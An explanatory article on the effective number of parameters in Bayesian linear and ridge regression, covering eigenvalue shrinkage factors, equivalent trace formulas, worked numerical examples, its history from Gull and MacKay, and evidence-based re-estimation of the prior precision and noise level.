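# The effective number of parameters: how much data constrains a model

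## What does it mean for data to constrain a parameter?

In statistics and machine learning, the effective number of parameters, also called effective dimension or effective dimensionality, measures how many of a model's adjustable numbers a particular data set constrains. Unlike the raw parameter count, which depends only on the model, it also depends on the data and on how firmly the modeller assumed in advance that the parameters are small. It need not be a whole number, and it is often far below the raw count. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes regressions with thousands of coefficients where the data are informative about only a few directions in parameter space. Statisticians use the effective number to decide how tightly to restrict a model and to predict how much worse it will do on new data than on the data used to fit it.

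The number of parameters can overstate how much data constrains a model, even when there are only two. Suppose a model predicts every response as w₁ + w₂. Ten measurements with an average of 3 are good evidence that the sum is about 3, but they give no evidence about how it splits between w₁ and w₂, since 1 and 2 fit exactly as well as 5 and −2, or 1,000 and −997. A million more measurements would determine the sum more precisely but would still give no evidence about the split. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) uses a sum of parameters as its example of a parameter count that doesn't reflect the model's statistical behaviour.

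Milder versions of that model turn up in real work. The standard model of cosmology has six parameters, and Handley and Lemos (2019) point out in *Quantifying dimensionality* that different kinds of observation constrain different combinations of the six. To count how many parameters a survey has measured, we therefore need to find these combinations and measure how tightly the data constrain each one. Both can be done exactly for linear models with Gaussian noise.

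### The linear model and its posterior

Take n data points and k features, where a feature is any number computed from the input: the input itself, its square, a sine wave of it. Let Φ be the n by k matrix with a row for each data point and a column for each feature, w the vector of k parameters and y the vector of n responses. The model is

y = Φw + ε,

where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The predictions are linear in w, though they can be as curved as you like in the input.

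A Bayesian treatment adds a prior, a probability distribution that describes the parameters before any data arrive. Here each parameter has its own Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision, and a larger α means a stronger assumption that the parameters lie near zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the data given the parameters. The product, up to a constant, is the posterior: what remains plausible after the data. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum,

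‖y − Φw‖²/(2σ²) + α‖w‖²/2,

plus a constant. This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives,

S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + αI)⁻¹,

and its mean is the point where the first derivative vanishes,

m = (ΦᵀΦ + ασ²I)⁻¹Φᵀy.

S does not contain y. When the noise level is known, the remaining uncertainty depends on which inputs the experimenter chose and how noisy the readings are, but not on the values of the readings.

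The formula for m has an older life outside Bayesian statistics. Ordinary least squares picks the w that minimises ‖y − Φw‖², and to do so it has to invert ΦᵀΦ. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, explains how this goes wrong. If some features are highly correlated, ΦᵀΦ is nearly singular and the estimate swings about with the noise. If k exceeds n, the matrix has no inverse and least squares has no unique answer. In 1970 Hoerl and Kennard proposed adding a positive number ρ to the diagonal, which is the same as minimising ‖y − Φw‖² + ρ‖w‖². That is ridge regression. Multiply the minus-log posterior above by 2σ² and the ridge objective drops out, with

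ρ = ασ²,

a correspondence that the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) works through in detail. The ridge estimate is the posterior mean. What looks like a numerical repair amounts to an assumption about how large the parameters are compared with the noise.

We can also interpret ρ by treating the prior as a small batch of earlier data. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), a paper on the geometry of statistical methods, treats ridge regression as ordinary least squares on a data set enlarged with fictitious observations whose responses are all zero. In the present notation there are k of these, one per parameter, and each is a measurement of zero for √ρ times that parameter.

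### Directions and eigenvalues

The matrix ΦᵀΦ is a Gram matrix: its entries are the inner products between pairs of columns of Φ. In the sum example, every row of Φ is (1, 1), so with ten data points all four entries equal 10. Because ΦᵀΦ is symmetric, it has k perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches. The stretch factors are its eigenvalues. From here on, λ_i is the i-th eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ/σ², and v_i is the matching eigenvector of length one.

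Moving the parameters one unit along v_i, from any w, changes the n predictions by the vector Φv_i. The squared length of that vector, divided by σ², is λ_i, so the eigenvalue measures how far the predictions move relative to the noise. A step that moves the predictions a long way would be detectable from the data, but no measurement at these inputs could detect a step that leaves them unchanged. In the sum example with σ² = 1, the eigenvalue is 20 along (1, 1)/√2, where the sum changes, and 0 along (1, −1)/√2, where only the difference changes.

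Adding αI to a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors, so the posterior covariance S has the same ones. The posterior precision along v_i is the sum of λ_i from the data and α from the prior, so the variance is 1/(λ_i + α). With α = 1 in the sum example, the variance along the sum direction falls from 1 to 1/21, or about 0.05, while the variance along the difference direction stays at 1, its prior value. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) plots a two-parameter model of this sort under several prior precisions and noise levels. The width of the posterior depends only on the prior along the line of equally good solutions, and mainly on the noise across that line.

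Looking at the parameters one at a time would hide this. The posterior variances of w₁ and w₂ are each the average of 0.05 and 1, about 0.52. Even after a million readings, both would still be about 0.5, because the data would determine one combination of w₁ and w₂ almost perfectly and the other not at all. From these variances alone, one might wrongly conclude that the data had half-constrained each parameter and that a larger sample might constrain both fully. This is why we have to count along eigenvectors.

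The posterior mean splits up in the same way. In eigenvector coordinates, as *Mathematics of Data Science* shows, ridge regression falls apart into separate one-dimensional problems. In each of them the estimate is the least-squares value multiplied by

λ_i/(λ_i + α).

The fraction is the Wiener filter, a classical method for recovering a signal from noise, with λ_i/α as the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i. It is close to 1 when λ_i is much larger than α and close to 0 when λ_i is much smaller. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) compares this with a method that keeps the strongest directions whole and discards the rest. Ridge regression makes the same cut gradually, and ρ determines where it falls. For linear-Gaussian inverse problems, *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) finds that the mean shrinks little and the variance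 drops a lot in directions with strong data, while directions with weak data keep roughly the prior mean and variance. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions over all directions.

### MacKay's picture

MacKay (1992) illustrated the two-dimensional case in *Bayesian Interpolation*, crediting the framework to Gull and Skilling. In his figure, a circle centred on the origin represents the prior, which is equally wide in every direction. An ellipse centred on the least-squares solution is a contour of the likelihood, the probability of the data viewed as a function of the parameters. The ellipse is narrow in the direction of the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue, because a small step that way makes the fit much worse. It is long in the direction of the eigenvector with the small eigenvalue. The most probable parameters lie between the two centres, though not on the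 straight line joining them. They are close to the least-squares solution along the narrow direction, but the prior pulls them most of the way to zero along the long direction.

Suppose the two features in the sum example differ slightly, with five rows equal to (1.1, 0.9) and five equal to (0.9, 1.1), while σ² and α are still 1. The eigenvalues are now 20 and 0.2, so the data carry only a little information about the difference. The least-squares estimate along the difference direction has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so errors of that size are common. If the true parameters are 2 and 1, that estimate is one standard deviation too high, and the sum is exactly right, least squares returns 3.58 and −0.58. Ridge regression keeps 20/21 of the coordinate along the sum and one sixth of the coordinate along the difference, and returns 1.78 and 1.08.

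That is much nearer the truth, but mostly because of the prior. If the true parameters had been 5 and −2, ridge regression would have returned about 2.0 and 0.8 even from error-free readings. In a poorly measured direction, the estimate mostly reflects the prior, which helps only if the prior is good.

A parameter is well measured only in comparison with its prior. *Measuring the effective complexity of cosmological models* (Kunz, Trotta and Parkinson, 2006) gives the example of the total energy density of the universe, in units where 1 means that space is flat. Observations at the time gave a value of 1 with an uncertainty of about 0.02. They constrain the density well if the theory allows anything from 0 to 2, but add almost no information if the theory already confines it to within about 0.00001 of 1.

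Units matter for the same reason. As Ding notes, ridge regression gives different answers when a feature is rescaled. Switching a length from metres to millimetres multiplies its column in Φ by a thousand and its diagonal entry in ΦᵀΦ by a million, while α keeps the same value but now applies to a parameter in different units. The usual convention is to standardise every feature to mean zero and variance one before fitting, which removes the effect of units but is still a choice about the prior. α itself can be set from the data, using a quantity called the evidence.

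### No more directions than data points

Φ has a second Gram matrix, ΦΦᵀ, which is n by n and holds the inner products between data points rather than between features. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the proof is short. Suppose ΦᵀΦv = dv with d not zero. Multiply both sides by Φ:

ΦΦᵀ(Φv) = d(Φv).

So Φv is an eigenvector of ΦΦᵀ with the same eigenvalue d. If d is nonzero, Φv is nonzero too, because Φv = 0 would make ΦᵀΦv = dv zero. Perpendicular eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ also stay perpendicular after multiplication by Φ, so they remain distinct. The same argument with Φ and Φᵀ swapped takes eigenvectors of ΦΦᵀ to eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ.

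One matrix has k eigenvalues and the other has n, so at most min(n, k) can differ from zero. Three data points can therefore constrain at most three directions in parameter space, however many parameters the model has. Maddox and colleagues state as a theorem that when n is smaller than k, the posterior variance exactly equals the prior variance in a subspace of k − n dimensions.

Anyone who needs the eigenvalues can compute them from whichever matrix is smaller. The exact calculations take time proportional to the cube of n or of k, and storing the k by k covariance matrix for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, would take around 2,500 terabytes (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*).

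The effective number of parameters can't exceed min(n, k), and noise can keep it well below that limit. Kunz and colleagues generated data from a polynomial with six coefficients, then fitted polynomials with more and more coefficients and measured how many the data constrained. (For a linear model, their measure is the same sum of fractions, with the prior variance set to 1.) With ten precise readings, the count grew until the model had about ten coefficients, then stayed flat. With four precise readings, it levelled off at four. Ten readings with 200 times as much noise gave a result much like the one from four precise readings. The number of data points limits how many eigenvalues can be non-zero, while the noise and the placement of the inputs determine how many are large compared with α.

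### The hat matrix

The fitted values, usually written ŷ, are the model's predictions at the training inputs. For ridge regression they are Φm, and substituting the formula for m gives

ŷ = Hy, where H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The n by n matrix H is called the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y, a name credited to the statistician John Tukey. Each row holds the weights that combine the responses into one fitted value, and each diagonal entry is the amount a fitted value changes when its own response increases by one. In the original sum example, every entry of H is 2/21, so every fitted value is 20/21 of the average response.

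When ρ = 0 and ΦᵀΦ is invertible, H is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Ding notes that this fails when ρ is above zero. H multiplies the part of y along Φv_i by λ_i/(λ_i + α), and applying H again shrinks that part further.

Training error is the average squared difference between the responses and the fitted values on the data used to fit the model. Test error is the same average on new data. Training error is usually lower because each fitted value depends partly on its own response, including the noise in that response.

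## How is the effective number of parameters calculated?

Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares estimate along each eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ by its own factor, and the effective number of parameters, γ, is the sum of these shrinkage factors over all k directions:

γ = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + … + λ_k/(λ_k + α).

Where λ_i equals α, the data and the prior contribute equal precision, and the direction counts as half a parameter. MacKay called γ the number of good parameter measurements, which is a fair description when every eigenvalue is either much larger or much smaller than α. It can mislead when there are many weak directions. For example, ten thousand directions with λ_i at one hundredth of α give a γ of about 99, although the data have measured none of them well.

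### Three other formulas for the same number

Calculating γ does not require finding any eigenvalues. The derivations use two facts about the trace of a square matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries): the trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and trace(AB) = trace(BA).

Start with the posterior covariance S, whose eigenvalues are 1/(λ_i + α). Each term of γ is one minus something simple:

λ_i/(λ_i + α) = 1 − α/(λ_i + α).

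Adding up over the k directions gives

γ = k − α·trace(S).

The trace of S is the sum of the posterior variances of the individual parameters, so this formula needs no eigenvectors. In the model that predicts w₁ + w₂ from ten readings, with σ² and α both 1, the two posterior variances add up to 22/21. So γ = 2 − 22/21 = 20/21, which means the data constrain about one parameter. Antorán Cabiscol extends the formula to parameters with unequal priors by replacing αI with the matrix of prior precisions, A, both in the formula and inside S, which gives γ = k − trace(AS).

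The hat matrix H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹Φᵀ gives another route. Moving the last factor to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

trace(H) = trace((ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ).

The eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are σ²λ_i, and ρ = ασ². Each eigenvalue of the matrix on the right is therefore σ²λ_i/(σ²λ_i + σ²α), the noise variance cancels, and

γ = trace(H).

So γ is the sum of each fitted value's sensitivity to its own response. In the model of ten readings, the ten diagonal entries are each 2/21, and they again add up to 20/21. For ridge regression, this trace also equals the degrees of freedom as defined by the statistician Bradley Efron, whose definition applies to any fitting method.

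The last formula uses the Gram matrix between data points, K = ΦΦᵀ. Multiplying out shows that

Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + ρI) = (ΦᵀΦ + ρI)Φᵀ,

because both sides equal ΦᵀΦΦᵀ + ρΦᵀ. Multiply on the left by (ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹ and on the right by (ΦΦᵀ + ρI)⁻¹, and the result is

(ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + ρI)⁻¹.

Put Φ in front of both sides. The left side becomes H and the right side becomes K(K + ρI)⁻¹, so

γ = trace(K(K + ρI)⁻¹).

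This is the formula to use when k is much larger than n.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has four parameters and the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/σ² are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. The table lists what each direction contributes.

| λ_i | counted as, α = 1 | posterior variance, α = 1 | counted as, α = 10 | counted as, α = 1, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
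| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| total | 2.490 | 1.510 | 1.510 | 3.398 |

With α = 1, summing directly gives γ = 2.49. The posterior variances add up to 1.51, and 4 − 1 × 1.51 = 2.49. For the other two methods, suppose the noise variance is 4 and there are 20 data points. Then ρ = 4, and K has the eigenvalues 400, 40, 4 and 0.4, plus sixteen zeros. The hat matrix is K(K + 4I)⁻¹, and its trace is 400/404 + 40/44 + 4/8 + 0.4/4.4, which is again 2.49.

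Making the prior ten times as precise lowers γ to 1.51. (The posterior variances under the original prior also total 1.51, but only because these eigenvalues are spaced evenly in powers of ten around 1.) Taking ten readings wherever there was one multiplies every eigenvalue by ten and raises γ to 3.40. Dividing α by ten would have the same effect on γ, which depends only on the ratios λ_i/α.

### The variance that disappears and the variance that remains

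Before any data arrive, each parameter has variance 1/α and the total over all parameters is k/α. Afterwards the total is trace(S). Dividing γ = k − α·trace(S) by α gives

k/α − trace(S) = γ/α.

Maddox and colleagues call the left-hand side the posterior contraction. In the example with α = 1, the total variance falls from 4 to 1.51, a drop of 2.49. With α = 10 it falls from 0.4 to 0.249, a drop of 0.151, which is γ = 1.51 times the prior variance of 0.1. So γ is the drop in total variance divided by the prior variance of one parameter.

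For predictions, γ measures the uncertainty that remains after the data. The posterior covariance of the n fitted values is ΦSΦᵀ, which equals σ²H, so their variances add up to σ²γ. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning*, a 2026 paper on learning the solutions of physical equations from examples, likewise treats γ as a total that the training inputs share. In the four-parameter example, the data reduce the sum of the fitted values' variances from 111.1σ² to 2.49σ². A well-measured direction contributes about σ² to the remaining sum, because estimating it lets in one reading's worth of noise. An unmeasured direction contributes nothing, because the fitted values don't depend on it.

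Antorán Cabiscol notes that the diagonal entry of H for a data point is the posterior variance of its fitted value divided by the noise variance, and that it can't exceed 1. The entry is small when other data points already determine the prediction there, so a data set full of near-duplicates has a small γ no matter how many points it contains.

When n is smaller than k, at least k − n of the λ_i are zero, and in those directions the posterior variance 1/(λ_i + α) equals the prior variance 1/α. This proves the theorem of Maddox and colleagues that k − n directions keep their prior variance. They also extend the theorem to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, where the posterior has no simple formula. The likelihood of such a model depends on the parameters only through Φw. When n is smaller than k, we can rotate the axes of parameter space so that k − n of the new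 columns of Φ contain only zeros. The rotation doesn't change a Gaussian prior of equal width in all directions, and the likelihood doesn't depend on the k − n coordinates that correspond to those columns, so their posterior is the same as their prior.

Moving the parameters along these directions leaves the training predictions unchanged, but predictions on new inputs may change. For example, ten readings of w₁ + w₂ don't determine w₁ alone, which is the prediction for an input with the features (1, 0). Maddox and colleagues fitted a model with sine-wave features, moved its parameters along an unmeasured direction, and found that its predictions between the training points also barely changed. This result depends on the new inputs resembling the training inputs, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

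### How γ responds to the prior and to the data

γ lies between 0 and min(n, k), because each term is at least 0 and less than 1 and at most min(n, k) of them are above zero.

Each non-zero term λ_i/(λ_i + α) shrinks as α increases, and γ goes to zero as α grows without limit. As α goes to zero, which corresponds to having no prior, γ approaches the number of non-zero eigenvalues. For ordinary least squares with independent features, this is k, the plain parameter count.

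More data raise γ, and the amount has an exact formula. A new data point whose features form the column vector φ adds φφᵀ/σ² to the posterior precision. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result on inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, gives the new posterior covariance:

S − Sφφᵀ S/(σ² + φᵀSφ).

Taking traces, γ rises by

α‖Sφ‖²/(σ² + φᵀSφ).

This increase in γ is never negative, and it is always below 1 because no eigenvalue of αS exceeds 1, which makes α‖Sφ‖² at most φᵀSφ. One reading therefore adds less than one effective parameter, and usually much less. In the model with ten readings of w₁ + w₂, an eleventh reading of the sum raises γ from 0.952 to 0.957. A reading of the difference w₁ − w₂ instead would raise it to 1.62.

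### Conventions that change the answer

The formula has several forms, and mixing two of them gives a wrong number. One difference is whether the eigenvalues are divided by the noise variance. MacKay's eigenvalues include the noise precision 1/σ², so they go with α. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* leaves the noise out of the eigenvalues and puts it in the penalty ρ, which is σ² divided by the prior variance. Both give the same γ. In the example with σ² = 4, the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are 400, 40, 4 and 0.4, and combining them with α = 1 instead of ρ = 4 gives 3.06 instead of 2.49. In the paper by Maddox and colleagues, the main text omits σ² from the formula for the contraction, while the appendix includes it. Their α² is the prior variance, so 1/α² plays the role of MacKay's α.

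Papers also differ in whether they state the penalty as a total or per data point. Fernández, Woodruff and Yasuda (2019), in *Tight Kernel Query Complexity of Kernel Ridge Regression and Kernel k-means Clustering*, add the penalty to K directly, as in the formula with ρ above. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* multiplies the penalty by n first, so an eigenvalue x of K counts as x/(x + nλ), where λ is the penalty per data point. With σ² = 1 and 100 data points, a penalty of 0.01 per point is a total of 1 and gives the same 2.49 as before. Treating 0.01 as the total would give 3.90.

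The convention also affects how γ changes with sample size. If ρ stays fixed, ten times the data raises γ from 2.49 to 3.40. If the penalty per data point stays fixed, the total penalty grows tenfold along with the eigenvalues, and γ stays at 2.49. In Bayesian terms, the prior then becomes more precise with every reading.

Most regression software doesn't penalize the intercept, the constant term of the model. This gives the intercept a prior precision of zero, so it counts as exactly one parameter. *Designing for Prediction* (2026), a paper on planning sample sizes, accordingly shows that the diagonal entries of the hat matrix add up to 1 plus the sum of the fractions for the other features.

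### Curvature and covariance

Maddox and colleagues define the sum of fractions for any symmetric matrix. If the matrix A has eigenvalues a_i and z is a positive constant, then

N(A, z) = Σ a_i/(a_i + z).

They apply it both to the Hessian of the loss, which measures curvature, and to the posterior covariance, and the two results move in opposite directions as data are added. When they gave a linear model with 200 sine and cosine features up to 500 data points, one at a time, the count for the Hessian rose towards a ceiling and the count for the posterior covariance fell towards zero. A small neural network followed the same pattern. Readers of that paper therefore have to check which matrix "effective dimensionality" refers to.

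In the linear model, the Hessian of the minus-log likelihood is ΦᵀΦ/σ², so γ = N(ΦᵀΦ/σ², α). γ measures how much the data have determined. In the four-parameter example with α = 1, it is 0 with no data, 2.49 with the original data and 3.40 with ten times as much. The count for the posterior covariance, N(S, 1), falls from 2 to 0.90 to 0.43 as the data increase, because it measures the remaining uncertainty, on a scale that depends on z.

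Maddox and colleagues prove how such counts fit together. For an invertible matrix,

N(A⁻¹, 1/z) = k − N(A, z).

The proof takes one line, since 1 − a/(a + z) = z/(a + z), which equals (1/a)/(1/a + 1/z). But the inverse of S is ΦᵀΦ/σ² + αI, the Hessian of the full penalised loss, so using its eigenvalues in the formula for γ gives a result that is too high. With α = 1, the full Hessian in the example has the eigenvalues 101, 11, 2 and 1.1, and the formula with z = 1 gives 3.10. With no data at all it would give 2, because each direction would count as 1/(1 + 1), and a model with a thousand parameters and no data would appear to have five hundred effective parameters. Calculating γ from a Hessian that includes the penalty therefore requires subtracting α from each eigenvalue first.

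### Quantities with similar names

The sum of the squared shrinkage factors is closely related to γ. If the experiment were repeated many times with the same true parameters and fresh noise, the fitted values Hy would have covariance σ²H², so their variances would add up to σ² times this sum. In the example the sum is 2.07, while γ is 2.49. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), a theoretical paper on how error falls as data grow, replaces the sum of squares with γ to get an upper bound on the variance.

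The posterior variance of the fitted values includes error from shrinking the estimate towards zero as well as error from noise. The gap of 0.42 is the shrinkage error divided by σ², averaged over true parameters drawn from the prior. Each direction contributes f(1 − f) to the gap, where f is its shrinkage factor, so the half-measured direction, with f = 0.5, contributes 0.25.

The participation ratio differs more from γ. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. In the example that is 111.1² / 10,101, or 1.22, because the eigenvalue of 100 is much larger than the rest. The formula contains neither α nor σ², and multiplying every eigenvalue by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio describes how evenly the variation is spread over directions, not whether the data are plentiful or precise enough to measure any of them.

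Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the participation ratio "effective dimension" and computes it for the internal activations of 52 image classifiers. Networks with a higher value in their last layer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.75 after controlling for model size. Maddox and colleagues report that, among neural networks that fit their training data well, those with lower effective dimensionality make better predictions. Despite the shared name, Yadav measures the spread of activations and Maddox and colleagues measure the curvature of the loss, so the findings don't contradict each other.

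*Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses two more summaries of this kind for network data: the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and a measure based on the entropy of the eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1. These summaries equal 1.11 and 1.43 in the example. Neither includes a prior or a noise level.

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* gives the name to something else again. It starts from the mutual information between parameters and data, the average amount that the data are expected to teach about the parameters. In the linear model this is

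I = ½ Σ log(1 + λ_i/α),

and the paper defines its effective dimension as 2I/log n. In the example 2I is 7.80, so with 20 data points the result is 2.60, which happens to be close to γ. If the same eigenvalues had come from only five data points it would be 4.85, more than the number of parameters, which can never happen with γ.

However, the paper proves that γ is exactly the rate at which 2I grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The derivative of log(1 + λ_i/α) with respect to log(1/α) is indeed λ_i/(λ_i + α). In the example, ten times the data raises 2I from 7.80 to 14.61. Dividing the increase by log 10 gives 2.96, an average of γ as it rises from 2.49 to 3.40. Once the data have measured a direction well, more data add almost nothing to its contribution to γ, but each tenfold increase still adds the same amount to the information about it.

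### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used the effective number of parameters before Bayesians did, in smoothing, which means drawing a curve through scattered points without following every wobble. A smoothing spline, for instance, is a chain of polynomial pieces with a penalty on curvature. It can have as many coefficients as there are data points, so the number of coefficients doesn't measure how flexible the curve is. Maddox and colleagues credit William Cleveland's 1979 paper on smoothing scatterplots with bringing the effective number of parameters into the smoothing literature, and note that Hastie and Tibshirani used it in 1990 for models that add up several smooth curves.

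The Bayesian version came from image reconstruction. In 1989 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Gull published *Developments in Maximum Entropy Data Analysis*, which Maddox and colleagues identify as the first Bayesian use of the effective number of parameters. An astronomical image can have far more pixels than independent measurements, just as a regression can have more parameters than data points. In 1992 MacKay applied Gull's derivation to curve fitting and, in a companion paper, extended it to neural networks.

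The effective number of parameters, γ, also helps determine how many entries of K a program must read to solve a ridge regression approximately. Fernández and colleagues proved that in the worst case any algorithm must read at least about nγ/ε entries, where ε is the permitted relative error, even if it chooses each entry based on the ones it has already read. An existing method comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit. K has n² entries, so when γ is small a program can skip most of them.

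Gull used the count to help set α. Gull and Skilling (1999) explain in *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual* why their software needed this. Their prior for an image is exp(αS), where S is the image's entropy, a score that falls as the image departs from a default. Entropy has the units of total brightness, so α has the inverse units, and its value can't be derived from general principles before the data arrive.

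## How does it help to choose the prior and the noise level?

Gull compared values of α by how probable each one makes the observed data. In the linear model, the best value of α depends on γ, as does the best estimate of the noise variance σ² when that is also unknown. Training error can't be used to choose either one. It is always lowest when α is zero, because any prior pulls the parameters away from the values that fit best.

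### The evidence and the Occam factor

The evidence for a model is the probability of the data after averaging over the parameters, with each parameter value weighted by its prior probability:

p(y | α, σ²) = ∫ p(y | w, σ²) p(w | α) dw.

Suppose a model has one parameter, with a uniform prior over a range of width 20, and fits the data well only when the parameter lies in a stretch of width 0.5. Other values add almost nothing to the average likelihood, so the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood times 0.5/20, or 1/40. MacKay calls this fraction the Occam factor, a name he takes from Gull. It is the ratio of the parameter volume that is plausible after seeing the data to the volume that was plausible before. We can think of the model as 40 narrower models, of which the data eliminate all but one.

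A flexible model can fit many different data sets, but the probabilities it assigns to all possible data sets must add up to 1, so each gets a smaller share. MacKay sketched this as two curves over possible data sets, a tall narrow one for a simple model and a low wide one for a flexible model. Later authors reproduced the sketch unchanged until Murray and Ghahramani (2005) computed the curves for a toy problem in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*.

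For the linear model the integral has an exact answer. With m the posterior mean, the log evidence is

log p(y | α, σ²) = −‖y − Φm‖²/(2σ²) − α‖m‖²/2 − ½ Σ log(1 + λ_i/α) − (n/2) log(2πσ²).

The first term is the misfit, and the next two are the logarithm of the Occam factor. In direction i, the ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation is √(α/(λ_i + α)), and the sum of logarithms comes from multiplying these ratios. In the example with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and α = 1, the product is 0.02, so the data shrink the plausible volume about fiftyfold. The term α‖m‖²/2 appears because a Gaussian prior isn't flat, and it lowers the evidence when the fitted parameters are far from zero.

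Lowering α improves the fit but makes the sum of logarithms larger. The best α balances the two.

### Two conditions at the maximum

To find the maximum, differentiate the log evidence with respect to α. The posterior mean m also changes with α, but m minimises the sum of the misfit and the penalty, so a small change in m has no first-order effect. The derivative of −½ log(1 + λ_i/α) is λ_i/(λ_i + α) divided by 2α, and adding up over directions gives γ/(2α). Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

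−‖m‖²/2 + γ/(2α) = 0, or α‖m‖² = γ.

For the noise, write β = 1/σ² for the noise precision. Every λ_i is proportional to β, so the same sum of logarithms now contributes −γ/(2β), and the last term of the log evidence contributes n/(2β). The condition is

−‖y − Φm‖²/2 + (n − γ)/(2β) = 0, or ‖y − Φm‖²/σ² = n − γ.

The condition for α is easier to read as 1/α = ‖m‖²/γ. It estimates the prior variance of a parameter as the average squared size of the fitted parameters, but divides by γ instead of k. The prior has pulled the unmeasured directions to nearly zero, so they add almost nothing to ‖m‖², and counting them would underestimate the size of the parameters. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026), a paper on networks that add up separate effects, describes the rule as the mean squared weight per effective direction.

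The condition for the noise generalizes the n − 1 used to estimate a variance from a sample. Fitting the sample mean absorbs one reading's worth of noise, so the scatter around that mean is a little too small, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for it. A regression with k well-measured parameters absorbs k readings' worth, so the usual estimate divides by n − k. With a prior, the regression absorbs only γ readings' worth, so the divisor becomes n − γ. This rule holds on average over parameters drawn from the prior. For one fixed set of true parameters, the expected residual differs because shrinkage adds its own error. MacKay contrasts this approach with the discrepancy principle, an older rule that adjusts α until the misfit equals n. In his treatment, the size of the misfit determines the noise level and is not used directly to choose α.

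Adding the two conditions shows that the misfit divided by σ², plus α‖m‖², must equal n at the maximum. This gives a simple check on any program that searches for the maximum.

### The re-estimation algorithm

Both conditions have γ and m on one side, and these depend on α and σ², so they don't give the answer directly. MacKay's procedure is to guess α and σ², compute m and γ, and then set

α = γ/‖m‖² and σ² = ‖y − Φm‖²/(n − γ),

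repeating until the numbers stop changing.

In the earlier example with four parameters and 20 data points, the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are 400, 40, 4 and 0.4. Suppose the least-squares estimates along the four eigenvectors are 3, −2, 1 and 4, and the sum of squared residuals is 40. The updates below start from α = 1 and σ² = 4.

| | α | σ² | γ | α‖m‖² | misfit/σ² | n − γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
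| start | 1.000 | 4.00 | 2.49 | 12.51 | 11.99 | 17.51 |
| after one update | 0.199 | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 15.41 | 16.71 |
| after two | 0.199 | 2.53 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 16.65 | 16.68 |
| after three | 0.197 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 16.68 |

The starting prior has variance 1, which makes a coordinate of 3 surprising. The first update raises the variance to about 5. The noise estimate falls, so γ rises from 2.49 to 3.32, mostly because of the two weakest directions. The estimate along the weakest direction rises from 0.36 to 1.78, compared with a least-squares value of 4.

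There is a second route to the same fixed point. Expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for models with unobserved quantities, sets 1/α to the average squared size of a parameter under the whole posterior, which gives

α = k/(‖m‖² + trace(S)).

If α stops changing, then α‖m‖² = k − α·trace(S), which is γ. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) derives MacKay's updates both this way and directly from the derivatives, in a setting where each parameter has its own prior precision. The intermediate steps differ. Starting from α = 1, EM moves α to 0.285, while MacKay's update moves it to 0.199, close to its final value. EM never lowers the evidence in the linear-Gaussian model. MacKay's formula came without such a proof. *On Hyper-Parameter Estimation in Empirical Bayes* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2016) noted that the formula had remained mainly a heuristic,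 then gave it a formal justification.

### MacKay's experiments

MacKay tested the method on 37 noisy points from a curve with sharp corners. His model was a sum of 60 Cauchy functions, so it had more parameters than data points. These functions are bumps of the form 1/(1 + x²), and he spaced them equally along the axis. He fixed the noise at its true value and varied α. At α = 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the points, and at a very small α it oscillated and fit the noise. The evidence peaked at α = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0.

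He then compared this with choosing α by test error, using two test sets that were each more than twice the size of the training set. The best values of α for the two test sets fell on either side of the evidence maximum, and the gap between them, on a logarithmic scale, was wider than the interval from the evidence. So in this experiment, the evidence from 37 points narrowed down α more than a much larger amount of held-out data did. However, this was a single artificial data set with a known noise level, and the interval is valid only if the model is correct.

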